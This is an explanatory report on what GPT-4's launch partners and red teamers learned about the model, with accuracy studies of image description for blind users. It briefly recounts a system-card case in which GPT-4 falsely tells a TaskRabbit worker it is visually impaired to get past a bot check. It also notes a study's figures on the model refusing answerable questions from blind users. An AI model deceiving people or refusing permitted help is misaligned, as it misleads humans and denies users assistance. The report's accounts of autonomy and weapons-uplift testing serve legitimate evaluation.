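# What GPT-4's launch partners found out about the model, and how OpenAI learned of it

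## Who were GPT-4's launch partners, and what were they given?

The San Francisco company OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. It followed GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and could take images and text as input but answered only in text. Access was limited at first. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported on the day of the release that people could use the model through a $20-a-month subscription or join a waiting list.

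A handful of organisations had been using GPT-4 for weeks or months before the public could. OpenAI named these launch partners as building products on the model. They wanted products such as a maths tutor that would not give away the answer or a search tool for a bank's research library, and they tried the model on their own material. For safety testing, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to deliberately provoke bad behaviour. People building a product have reason to notice other things about a model, including what it does well.

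### Training, prompts and fine-tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the post that announced the model, described two stages of training. First the model learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, some from the internet and some licensed. This produces a base model, which can continue a text in all sorts of ways, many of them useless to someone who has asked a question. The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank the model's answers and further training makes it favour answers like the ones they preferred. OpenAI thought GPT-4's abilities came mainly from the first stage. RLHF did not raise its exam scores and, without extra effort, lowered them.

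A customer with access to the finished model can steer it with a prompt, which takes less work than fine-tuning. A prompt is the text that goes into the model, including what the user types and any standing instructions from the product's makers. For example, an instruction to act as a patient tutor changes GPT-4's answers without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model, because the developer trains it further on examples of the desired behaviour.

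OpenAI spent the six months before launch adjusting GPT-4, based on its own adversarial testing and lessons from ChatGPT. Any partner who started in the autumn of 2022 was therefore using earlier versions than the one the public got, and a fault present in October might have been gone by March.

### The six partners

The Government of Iceland reported six special development projects tied to GPT-4 in its launch-day press release, *Head start for Icelandic*. The organisations below are consistent with that count.

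**Khan Academy** is an American nonprofit that offers free lessons in maths, science and the humanities. Its people first saw the model in August or September 2022 (accounts differ). On launch day it opened a limited pilot of Khanmigo, a tutor for students and an assistant for teachers. Khan Academy wrote in *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit* that participants could use Khanmigo to get help with maths, prepare for Advanced Placement exams (US tests of college-level material for school pupils), or interview a simulated Cleopatra.

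**Duolingo**, which makes a language-learning app, says it began working with OpenAI on GPT-4 in September 2022 (Duolingo, 2023). It launched a new subscription tier, Duolingo Max, on the day GPT-4 was released. The tier had two GPT-4 features. Roleplay lets learners hold a written conversation with one of the app's characters, for instance in a café, and Explain My Answer tells them why an answer was wrong. Duolingo's staff could not write all the explanations in advance because, as the company told Innovation Leader, there are endless possible wrong translations. The features began with Spanish and French, according to *Duolingo*, a promotional customer story on OpenAI's site.

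Since 2012, the Danish company **Be My Eyes** has connected blind and partially sighted people with volunteers who help with everyday tasks, such as identifying a product or finding the way through an airport. Be My Eyes was the only partner to receive GPT-4's image input, which it used to build Virtual Volunteer, later renamed Be My AI. Users send a photo, get a description and can ask further questions. According to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, a small group of employees had been testing the feature since early February 2023. Ordinary users did not yet have access on launch day.

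**Morgan Stanley**'s wealth management division advises private investors. Morgan Stanley (2023) called itself one of "a handful of GPT-4 launch organizations" but did not say when it got access. It was developing an internal tool that answers financial advisers' questions from the bank's own research, with links to the source documents. According to Fortune (2023), the bank was still testing the tool with 300 advisers, and its head of analytics, Jeff McMillan, told Financial Advisor that the full rollout might be complete by late spring or early summer.

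**Stripe** processes payments for online businesses. It joined the GPT-4 beta in January 2023, according to the press release reproduced in FF News' *Stripe and OpenAI collaborate to monetize OpenAI’s flagship products*. The company then took 100 employees off their usual jobs to think up uses for the model. They listed 50, and OpenAI's *Stripe* (2023) reports that 15 of the resulting prototypes were strong candidates. A Stripe executive told Reuters that 14 prototypes were in the works (Tong, *Fintech startup Stripe integrating OpenAI’s new GPT-4 AI*). One of the first products was a version of Stripe's developer documentation that answers questions in plain language.

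The sixth project belonged to the **Government of Iceland** and **Miðeind**, an Icelandic language technology company. They wanted GPT-4 to write better Icelandic, a language with some 350,000 speakers. They had no new consumer product to announce, but Miðeind planned to use the model in its voice assistant, Embla. At the time of the launch, 40 volunteers had been working on the project for "the past few weeks". According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, a volunteer entered a prompt, GPT-4 produced four answers, and the volunteer picked the best and edited it into an ideal one. OpenAI called this RLHF, but the edited answers also served as worked examples, so the method partly resembled ordinary fine-tuning.

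Most partners were given a text model to build on. Be My Eyes could also use image input, Miðeind could feed corrections into training, and Morgan Stanley could call OpenAI's engineers.

### Casetext and Bing

Casetext, an American legal technology company, is one of two other early users outside the main list. It had a product on sale before GPT-4 was public. According to CBA National, OpenAI approached Casetext in October 2022, and the two began work on CoCounsel, an assistant that drafts legal memos, helps with research and extracts data from contracts. Casetext also says its testing began that month. Thomson Reuters, which later bought the company, says CoCounsel launched on 1 March 2023 and describes the early access as exclusive. The access can only have been exclusive within the legal business, since Khan Academy and Duolingo already had the model. Casetext staff also took part in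 the bar exam study that OpenAI cited when it launched GPT-4.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, went further and let the public use GPT-4 without naming it. It added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft admitted that the Bing preview had run on an early version for the previous five weeks. GeekWire reported the admission on launch day, a Tuesday, while Fortune (2023) dated it to the Wednesday. People with access to the preview had therefore been talking to GPT-4 since early February, and some had found that it argued with them.

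### The dates, and where they conflict

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Iceland's president leads a delegation to US technology companies, and the OpenAI collaboration grows out of it |
| June 2022 | OpenAI hires a head of sales |
| August 2022 | Sal Khan, founder of Khan Academy, gets access, by his own account |
| September 2022 | Khan Academy gets its first look, by its chief learning officer's account; Duolingo begins work with OpenAI |
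| October 2022 | OpenAI approaches Casetext |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Stripe joins the GPT-4 beta |
| Early February 2023 | Be My Eyes staff begin testing; Bing's preview starts running on an early GPT-4 |
| 1 March 2023 | Casetext launches CoCounsel |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 with text input only |
| September 2023 | OpenAI releases image input widely |

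The table has no row for the end of training because OpenAI's launch post doesn't give a date for it. OpenAI spent six months adjusting the model before its March release, so training had probably ended by about September 2022. Khan's account would make it August.

According to the interview summary in Moonshots' *AI & GPT-4 Revolutionize Education With Sal Khan* (2023), Khan received access in August 2022 under a non-disclosure agreement. The summary also says the agreement ran for six months before the launch on 14 March, which would put its start in mid-September. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, dates the first look at the model to September in her slides, *AI and Education*. She lists prototyping and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) with OpenAI from December, and a company-wide hackathon in January. Around the launch, Khan told a reporter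 that OpenAI had approached him "nearly half a year ago", which is later still. Most likely, the first contact came in the summer and Khan Academy began using the model in September. The exact month matters less than the gap between September and December, because by DiCerbo's dates the intensive work lasted about three months rather than six.

The conflict over dates matters more for Be My Eyes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V (the name for GPT-4 with image input; a system card is a developer's document on a model's risks and safeguards) describes the collaboration as "beginning in March, 2023". But OpenAI's customer story, written when the feature was still weeks away from users, describes employees testing it in early February. The story was written closer to the events and is more specific, so February is the better date for first use. March fits the next stage, a pilot with nearly 200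 blind and partially sighted testers that ran until early August. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for 25,000 descriptions a day. Blind users therefore learned nearly everything they did about the model after GPT-4's launch, though before the wide release of image input.

Khan Academy and Duolingo had the six months of early access that popular accounts describe, and Casetext had nearly that long. Stripe had two months or a little more, Be My Eyes about five weeks, and the Icelandic volunteers a few weeks.

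### Why OpenAI wanted partners

Money was one reason. *OpenAI Gears Up for Business*, a summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information, describes a sales effort that began in earnest when OpenAI hired a head of sales in June 2022. The new team offered companies access to GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface, along with engineers to help them build on it. The summary lists Khan Academy and Morgan Stanley among the customers. Large buyers could also pay for dedicated computing capacity, at prices from $264,000 a year for GPT-3.5 to $1.584 million for the most powerful version of GPT-4. OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $200 million for 2023, so a few contracts at the top price would have made a noticeable difference.

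OpenAI's sales team did not start every partnership, though. The relationships with Morgan Stanley and Iceland are older than the team. Morgan Stanley's dealings with OpenAI began more than a year before the launch, when, as McMillan told Financial Advisor, OpenAI was "an unknown company". The bank's innovation team was scouting Silicon Valley for new technology. Iceland also approached OpenAI first. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), published by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, traces the project to the May 2022 delegation, which toured technology companies to show them the language data Iceland had built up and ask them to use it. Stripe had a different tie to OpenAI, as it handles the payments for OpenAI's subscriptions.

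Khan Academy is the clearest case of OpenAI seeking out a partner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, contacted Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, in the summer of 2022. They hoped his nonprofit could show off the technology's benefits, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. In Gizmodo's *Khan Academy Head Wants AI to Assist Kids*, Khan said OpenAI was looking for a few partners with "social positive use cases" and also wanted its model to pass standardised exams. Khan Academy prepares pupils for such exams, so it was an obvious choice. Gizmodo did not report whether OpenAI wanted questions, marking or just advice from Khan Academy. The launch post featured exam results prominently, and OpenAI stated there that it had done no training specifically for the exams.

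In Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Should Chatbots Teach Our Children?*, co-host Bethany McLean read the same facts less charitably. She argued that OpenAI wanted to look harmless and helpful and found a wonderful brand name to do it with. Her account differs from Khan's mainly in tone, since he also describes a company looking for good examples. A tutor for children or a tool that describes photographs to blind people is a better example than a faster way to write marketing copy.

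Brockman said during the launch demonstration that OpenAI was also working with one partner, Be My Eyes, to develop image input and "get it ready for prime time", Øresund Startups reported. OpenAI was withholding the feature from everyone else, and Be My Eyes had users who would send it photographs of everything from fridge shelves to railway maps.

These motives bias the evidence. Much of what the partners reported first appeared in their own press releases or in OpenAI's customer stories, when both sides wanted the launch to go well. Khan was more open than most. He told Gizmodo that the early model had been getting its maths wrong.

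## What had OpenAI tested and reported, and what counts as unreported?

Khan's remark that the early GPT-4 got its maths wrong would count as a finding only if OpenAI had not published the same thing. The baseline is three documents OpenAI published at launch: the launch post, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives test scores and sample answers, and the *GPT-4 System Card*, which is attached to the technical report.

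OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. According to the system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, a date missing from the launch post. Khan could therefore have had access that month, as he said, though he would have been among the first outsiders to use it. OpenAI has edited the card since launch, and the baseline excludes later additions such as the paragraph on DALL-E 3, an image generator released later in 2023.

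### Exams, benchmarks and languages

Exam results take up much of the technical report. The main table has 34 rows, ranging from the bar exam and college entrance tests to three levels of sommelier theory exams. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. GPT-4 also got the top mark in AP biology, psychology and statistics.

OpenAI also published the scores on tests where GPT-4 did badly. It got 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams, no better than GPT-3.5, and solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. In maths, it scored 4 out of 5 in AP calculus but only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a competition for school pupils, where GPT-3.5 had scored 36. Anyone who had read that table closely would not have been surprised by a maths tutor that made mistakes.

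OpenAI ran most of the exams on versions of GPT-4 from 23 February and 1 March 2023, months newer than the versions the first partners started with.

The technical report also gives GPT-4's scores on seven academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. The best known is MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 got 86.4% of them right and GPT-3.5 got 70%. The other benchmarks test common sense, school science, reading comprehension, school maths and the ability to write short programs.

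GPT-4 scored 92% on the maths benchmark GSM-8K. OpenAI put five worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before the answer, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. It had also included some of the benchmark's practice questions in GPT-4's training, so it advised readers to treat the score as falling between the result of a fresh test and that of a test the model had specifically trained for. A partner who later found that GPT-4 does sums better when it works step by step was repeating a published result. But the benchmark checks only GPT-4's own answers, not whether it can find the mistake in a child's working, which is a large part of what a tutor does.

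OpenAI also tested GPT-4 in other languages, using machine translations of MMLU into 26 of them. GPT-4 scored 84.1% in Italian, 76.5% in Icelandic and 62% in Telugu, against 85.5% in English under the same conditions. In 24 of the 26 languages it beat GPT-3.5's English score. OpenAI had therefore published a respectable result for Icelandic before anyone read about Iceland's volunteers. But the test was multiple choice, and OpenAI recorded which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, so GPT-4 did not have to write any Icelandic. A model that reads a language well but writes it badly could do well on this test.

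In a test closer to everyday use, OpenAI gave both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 5,214 prompts, which people had sent to its products. Human raters, who weren't told which model wrote which answer, preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time.

### The image examples and the stated limits

OpenAI illustrated image input with seven examples, none of which showed a failure. In one, GPT-4 explains the joke in a picture of a bulky computer-monitor plug fitted to a phone. In others it adds up two figures from a chart of meat consumption, solves a physics problem set in French with a diagram, summarises pages of a research paper, and points out that a man is ironing at a board attached to the roof of a moving taxi. The last two are a meme about chicken nuggets and a cartoon about machine learning. OpenAI also gave scores on a few academic image benchmarks in the launch post, and it ran the exams with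 and without their pictures. The pictures made little difference to most scores. These results show that GPT-4 could interpret clear images, but they are little evidence of how it would handle a blurred photo of a tin held too close to the camera.

OpenAI was fairly open about the model's faults. It warned that GPT-4 hallucinates, or presents false statements as fact, and that it makes simple reasoning errors. It also said that the model had little information about events after September 2021, could accept obviously false statements from users, and could be confidently wrong without checking its work. OpenAI reported that RLHF had made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right. At launch, the company also published ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong.

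These warnings are broad, so it is hard for a partner to discover a new type of failure. If a language app's users catch GPT-4 inventing a grammar rule, they have found a hallucination, which OpenAI had already warned about. They add to OpenAI's account if they can say how often this happens, or on what kinds of questions.

### Was tutoring already a reported ability?

The launch post has a section on steerability, OpenAI's word for how far a developer can set the model's style and task. Developers set these in standing instructions, which OpenAI calls the system message. OpenAI's example was a tutor instructed to respond "in the Socratic style" and to "*never* give the student the answer" (quoted in the trade publication AIwire, 2023).

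The technical report has no such example. An unreported capability is something GPT-4 could do that was not described at launch in the technical report, the system card or the launch post. The post has to be included because otherwise Socratic tutoring would count as unreported, even though OpenAI was advertising it there. GPT-4's ability to play a Socratic tutor when told to was therefore already public.

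The example shows only that GPT-4 can ask leading questions and hold back an answer. It does not show whether the questions suit the pupil's actual mistake, or whether GPT-4 would keep this up for half an hour with a bored twelve-year-old who wants the answer. OpenAI itself conceded that the model did not always stay within the bounds of a system message. Nor could any single example show that pupils learn anything. Khan Academy still had to find out the answers to these questions.

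### What the red team looked for

OpenAI began recruiting its 50-odd outside experts in August 2022. It listed their main fields as fairness, AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare.

The list includes several of the partners' fields, but the red team mostly did not cover the same ground because of what OpenAI asked the experts to do. According to the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023), OpenAI paid the chemical engineer Andrew White to try to make the model "do something bad". Paul Röttger, who studies online hate speech, asked the model for an Al Qaeda recruitment message and for advice on self-harm, reported its responses, and tried again after OpenAI had made changes. Sifted reported that the legal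 experts were there to stop the model giving bad legal advice. A law firm would also want to know whether the model could give good advice.

Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the Financial Times. One was Anna Mills, a writing teacher at a California community college, who tested for "learning loss", the harm that an essay-writing machine might do to students. Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those hours hold for the whole group, 50 people spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, which is not much for the system card's twelve areas of risk, ranging from weapons to economic disruption.

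The experts used several versions of GPT-4. One, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, could follow instructions but had few safety measures. Others were earlier versions of the model OpenAI released. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. The center never had the final version and could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI wrote that the released version had improvements, such as a longer context, that were relevant to some of the weaknesses the center had found.

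Red teamers did record some things that GPT-4 was good at, when those could be dangerous. People researching weapons finished sooner with GPT-4 than with a search engine, in some cases by several hours. One chemistry tester connected the model to tools for searching scientific papers, looking up molecules and checking whether a supplier sold them. GPT-4 used these tools to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI included the test as a warning, since the same method might find substitutes for a poison. But the test also showed that GPT-4 could look things up in a collection of documents and act on what it found, which many businesses wanted.

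The testers were unrepresentative of users. OpenAI acknowledged that they tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. Murgia reports that Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African among them. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI used a broader group of more than 100 external testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*.

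Some members of the red team thought the testing was too narrow. Aviv Ovadya of Harvard argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that trying to break the model was not enough when it would affect public institutions and trust. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told the Financial Times that "things behave differently once they're actually in use". She was worried about crime, but the same reasoning explains why a partner with real customers might learn something that a hired tester would miss.

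### What received little testing

The clearest gap in OpenAI's reporting was on images. OpenAI placed both image input and custom fine-tuning "explicitly out of scope" of the March 2023 system card, so the card did not cover the areas in which Be My Eyes and the Icelandic project, the two partners with the most unusual access, were working. The public had only seven good examples of image input and a few benchmark scores until September, when OpenAI published the results of image tests in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

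OpenAI also gave long conversations little attention. The exams, benchmarks and preference test all score single answers. A tutor needs to remember what a pupil said ten minutes ago and stay consistent with it, but none of the published scores measures that.

Work with a company's own documents is a less clear-cut case. OpenAI had tested for closed-domain hallucination, in which a model that should use only the text it is given adds something that isn't there. GPT-4 did 29 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding this. OpenAI did not publish either model's rate, so a bank could not tell from this figure how often GPT-4 would make something up. It also did not report how well GPT-4 handled thousands of documents, some of them out of date. OpenAI was offering a few developers a version that could take in about 50 pages at once, and said it was still improving quality at that length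 and would "love feedback".

OpenAI reported almost nothing about ordinary use by disabled people. Its list of expert fields does not include disability or accessibility. In one of the system card's examples, a user asks for jokes about a man in a wheelchair. In another, GPT-4 tries to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and tells the worker that it has a vision impairment. OpenAI included both examples to illustrate risks, and neither concerns what a blind person might want from the model.

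### Five kinds of finding

A partner's reported discovery about GPT-4 may be one of several very different kinds, each with its own test. Elicitation, in the second row, means using prompting, added context, tools or further training to get a model to show an ability it has.

| Kind of finding | Test |
|---|---|
| New ability | Can GPT-4 do something that OpenAI's launch documents neither described nor gave reason to expect? |
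| Better elicitation | Does a change of prompt, context, tools or training improve something GPT-4 could already do? |
| Limit or failure | Does GPT-4 fail at a task, and does the finding add a rate, a cause or a setting to OpenAI's general warnings? |
| New use | Had OpenAI already shown the ability, so that only the job is new? |
| Withheld ability | Did OpenAI know that GPT-4 could do it, and keep it from some or all users? |

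In an invented example, a ferry company gets GPT-4 in January 2023 and builds an assistant that answers passengers' questions from its timetables. The assistant can find the next boat to a given island. This is a new use of a reported ability, because OpenAI had published good scores on reading comprehension. The assistant makes mistakes on journeys that involve changing boats until a programmer tells it to write out each leg before it answers. This is better elicitation, using a method OpenAI had already described.

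Then the assistant tells a family about a Sunday sailing that does not exist. So far, this is only an example of a failure OpenAI had warned about. The company learns more when it checks 200 answers and finds four invented sailings, all on public holidays.

An employee asks GPT-4 for a route map made of keyboard characters, and it produces one with the islands in roughly the right places. The launch documents don't mention drawing maps, so this could be a new ability. To find out, the company would have to test it on routes whose maps were unlikely to be in the training data, and repeat the request enough times to rule out luck. Finally, the company asks if passengers could send photos of their tickets. OpenAI refuses because it is giving image input only to Be My Eyes. Image input is a withheld ability that OpenAI had already announced.

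The map is the only possible unreported capability in the project, and the ferry company has no use for it. A real company might well never test it or tell anyone about it.

It can be hard to tell a new ability from better elicitation. If GPT-4 always fails a task with a plain request but succeeds with a clever prompt, it is true both that the prompt brought out an existing ability and that nobody knew of the ability until then. OpenAI expected cases like this and warned developers to plan for "capability jumps" from fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting. A sensible rule is to count the finding as a new ability if the plain request never works and OpenAI had published nothing similar, and to note what it took to bring the ability out. If the plain request works some of the time, the partner has improved on a known ability. Fine-tuning needs extra care, because the training examples may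 have taught the model something it could not do before.

### Why a gap in the report does not show that OpenAI was unaware

OpenAI did not publish everything it knew about GPT-4. The technical report's credits list 16 people under "Novel capability discovery", including all four of those listed under "Real-world use case evaluations". OpenAI did not say what either group found. The credits also list 11 people under "Launch partners & product operations", and one of them, Filipe de Avila Belbute Peres, was also in the capability discovery group. At least one employee could therefore have heard what partners had noticed while looking for new abilities himself.

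OpenAI also wrote in the launch post that it was "constantly discovering new and exciting tasks" that GPT-4 could handle with images, and that its benchmark results did not cover them all. It said its staff were using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming "with great impact", but gave no figures. If Stripe found that GPT-4 was useful in customer support, OpenAI may well have known this already from its own support work.

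Some red-team results also reached OpenAI without appearing in full in the system card. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested the model in English and Farsi and found more made-up names, numbers and events in Farsi, Murgia reported. The testers passed their findings to OpenAI, but the card's only mention of the problem is a general remark that GPT-4 performs less well for speakers of some languages. A partner who noticed the same problem in another language might have thought OpenAI didn't know about it.

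The documents can therefore show that a finding was unreported, but not that a partner made it first. Showing that requires other evidence, such as a dated message, an acknowledgement by OpenAI, or a change to the model that followed a complaint. The system card has one sentence on what OpenAI learned from talking to its launch partners. They had said that GPT-4 made it easier to build applications that might have been possible with GPT-3.5 but that developers had not explored because the older model was too "sensitive" to work with. By the tests above, this is mostly a report of easier elicitation and new uses, and it mentions no new abilities.

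## What did blind users of Be My Eyes find about image description?

Be My Eyes was the only launch partner with image input, and its users were likely to send messier photos than OpenAI's seven examples, because a blind person can't easily check whether the camera is pointing at a tin or at the hand holding it.

Be My AI sends a user's photo to GPT-4V with a written instruction from the app's makers, and the user's phone reads GPT-4V's description aloud. The user can then press "Ask More" and type or dictate questions, send more photos, or leave the chat and call a human volunteer. The makers' instruction strongly affects the description. Microsoft's Seeing AI, another app for blind people, also added GPT-4 descriptions. A guide-dog owner who reviewed both apps for the American Foundation for the Blind in *GPT-4 Image Recognition* (2024) found their descriptions very different but similarly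 accurate.

Be My AI users can't attach a question to the first photo, so they have to sit through a long description before they can ask what they want to know. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), six of 11 blind users saw this as a serious limitation. In everyday use, the median exchange contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app.

### Four claims from March 2023

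OpenAI's customer story on Be My Eyes gave four main examples of what GPT-4 could do with image input, which was a withheld ability. The table compares these examples with what OpenAI had already published.

| Claim | Nearest published example | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting meals from a photo of a fridge | Recognising and explaining everyday objects | New use |
| Guiding a user with a railway map | Reading a chart and a physics diagram | Possible new ability |
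| Picking out what matters on a cluttered web page | Summarising pages of a research paper | New use |
| Noticing that an object is a tripping hazard | Noticing what is odd about a man ironing on a taxi | New use |

The fridge example combines two known abilities, recognising food and writing recipes. There is little later evidence for this combination. For *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 visually impaired people who had used Be My AI for at least two months. One got a detailed recipe from the app, but he had typed in the ingredients, so GPT-4 didn't have to recognise them in a photo.

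The railway map is the example most likely to show a new ability. To give directions from a map, a model has to work out how places connect, which is harder than reading two figures off a chart. OpenAI wrote that a user had learned their location on the map and received point-by-point instructions for the journey. It did not name the railway or say whether anyone had checked the instructions, and only a small group of employees was testing the feature then. AppleVis' *Be My Eyes Unveils New Virtual Volunteer With Advanced Visual Recognition Capabilities* (2023) described the launch video the next day. The video also showed a user getting directions to a treadmill, but a promotional video is weak evidence because its makers can leave out failed attempts.

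Ordinary users had more modest success. Some of the people Xie and colleagues interviewed used Be My AI to read gate numbers and signs at airports, usually after someone else's directions had brought them close. When one woman was looking for a particular office, the app described a "wall with door" but left out the door number. She also complained that it would mention stairs ahead without saying how far away they were or whether they went up or down. She could learn that from her cane or guide dog. The railway story therefore remains an anecdote about what GPT-4V may have been able to do.

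There is better evidence that the model could interpret a screen. The AFB reviewer used a Windows add-on to send GPT-4 a picture of a computer desktop, and the model named every icon correctly. The reviewer did not test the harder task of deciding which parts of a shopping page a customer needs to hear.

The tripping hazard came from a remark by Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, Be My Eyes' chief technology officer, not from a test. He mentioned it as something that basic image-recognition apps could not explain to a user. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same interviews, includes an example that shows why this is difficult. A user sent Be My AI a photo of eggs in a frying pan and received a detailed description of the eggs and their surroundings, but she had to ask whether any shell had fallen in. Asking works for someone who already suspects a problem,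 but a person who doesn't know there is a ball on the floor has no reason to ask about it, so the first description has to include the warning.

### The pilot

The main record of the trial is roughly one page of the GPT-4V system card, which OpenAI published in September 2023. By then the pilot had grown from nearly 200 testers to 16,000, who requested 25,000 descriptions a day, or about 1.5 each.

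The testers reported hallucinations, other errors, and limits caused by the product's design and by policy. They were particularly concerned that the model could get basic things wrong in a matter-of-fact tone. One said the model had "very confidently" described a menu item that did not exist. Testers also wanted descriptions of people, which OpenAI treated as a policy question.

During the trial, testers noticed that the model got better at reading text and that its descriptions improved in quality and depth. OpenAI wrote that it had noticeably reduced the frequency and severity of hallucinations and errors.

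OpenAI did not publish an error rate for the start or the end of the trial, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. With users' permission, it could have had sighted checkers compare 400 randomly chosen descriptions with their photos to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. At this scale, even a 1% error rate would have meant 250 bad descriptions a day.

The testers' impressions can't fill this gap. Blind testers notice only the errors that come to light, for example when a waiter says the restaurant doesn't serve the dish they ordered. If they notice fewer errors, the model may be making fewer, or its errors may be more believable. Their reports of better text recognition are easier to trust, since a user can tell when an app that used to return half a label starts returning all of it.

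Blind users expected hallucinations before the pilot grew. On 15 March 2023, a commenter on AppleVis, a site for blind users of Apple products, worried that the feature would invent train platforms or shop signs. OpenAI had already warned that its text model hallucinated. The pilot confirmed that the problem extended to photos of everyday things, and Be My Eyes responded by telling users not to rely on the feature to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog.

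### What the red team had also found

The same system card has a longer section on red teaming, and the two groups' findings overlap. OpenAI's outside experts tested GPT-4V on material including scientific figures, medical scans and political images, and they also saw it make factual errors in an authoritative tone. It missed words, characters and mathematical symbols, and sometimes failed to recognise where things were or what the colours in a figure stood for. When two pieces of text were close together, it occasionally merged them into a term that did not exist. The invented menu item may have had the same cause, since short phrases are also close together on menus, but OpenAI did not explain it.

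The red team found some faults that Be My Eyes' testers were unlikely to encounter. Medically trained experts showed that GPT-4V could mix up left and right on scans, which show the patient's right side on the left of the image. When another tester uploaded state flags and asked which state to move to, the model favored whichever flag came first.

Confident mistakes and missed text could therefore have been found without blind users. According to OpenAI, people who used the feature daily for months could also notice it changing, ran into limits of the app as well as the model, and showed which descriptions they wanted most.

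OpenAI reported no findings from either group about blurred or badly aimed photos, which independent researchers later found were one of the main reasons the feature failed.

### How often are the answers wrong?

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures. Researchers had no way to collect usage data from commercial apps, so the team built its own version, VisionPal, using GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V. Twenty blind and partially sighted people each used it for two weeks between October and December 2024, producing 551 entries. The team then compared VisionPal's descriptions and answers with the photos.

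The first descriptions were very good, with no hallucinations in 91.8% of them. Only four had more than one. Follow-up questions went much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that their photos contained enough information to answer, with these results:

| Result | Share of answerable questions |
|---|---|
| Fully correct | 56.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 6.4% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22.2% |
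| Refused | 10.8% |
| Ignored, or lost to a technical fault | 4.0% |

Part of the gap arises because the researchers told GPT-4o to keep its first description to one sentence, which leaves little room for mistakes. Be My AI's descriptions are far longer, so the 91.8% may not apply to them. Users also tend to ask about harder details in follow-up questions. The most common request was to read text, and 34.6% of the answers to those requests contained something false. The mistakes were small and hard to notice, such as the wrong cooking time, or a dose of 100 mg where the label had 200.

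GPT-4o was inconsistent about which text it refused to read. It declined to read some text that it treated as sensitive, but transcribed one participant's letter about his salary in full. It often gave a confident answer even when text was too unclear to read.

Participants rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction. One man asked if there was any blue mould on his cheese and got the answer that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, he might have rated that answer highly.

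*Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) was a similar, earlier study by the same team, of 16 people using an older Microsoft model. Users were clearly less satisfied with that model, giving an average score of 2.76 out of 5. The accuracy scores are harder to compare because the two studies used different criteria. In the earlier study, only 32% of descriptions got full marks, which required matching how a person would describe the scene. In the newer one, a description got full marks if it contained nothing false.

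Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied Be My AI itself. Their 11 participants tried it in a laboratory and then used it at home for 10 days, for a total of 418 exchanges. Participants judged at least 286 of the 363 exchanges at home (79%) successful. This is higher than the share of correct answers in the VisionPal study, but the two figures measure different things, because a user can get what they need after several attempts or be satisfied with a wrong answer. A few participants accepted false information about microwave panels and washing-machine dials because they had no easy way to check it. Others used common sense to catch mistakes. When the app gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the owner knew the salad couldn't be that old.

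Interviews from the feature's first months show the same sorts of error, though they can't be used to estimate how often the errors occurred. Four of the 14 people Xie and colleagues interviewed had received descriptions of objects that weren't there, including one supposedly behind a woman in her photo. The AFB reviewer wrote that GPT-4 nearly always mistook the guide dog's harness for a purse or some other leather object.

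Human volunteers make mistakes too. A volunteer who turned out to be colour-blind told one man in the Xie interviews the wrong colour for a tie. Another interviewee liked that Be My AI mentioned things a relative might leave out, such as a picture frame on the wall. Volunteers were better at tasks that took several steps. Six interviewees had trouble getting Be My AI to help with dials. One of them called a volunteer, who watched her turn a thermostat from 69 to 71 degrees and told her when to stop.

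### Blurred, tilted and badly framed photos

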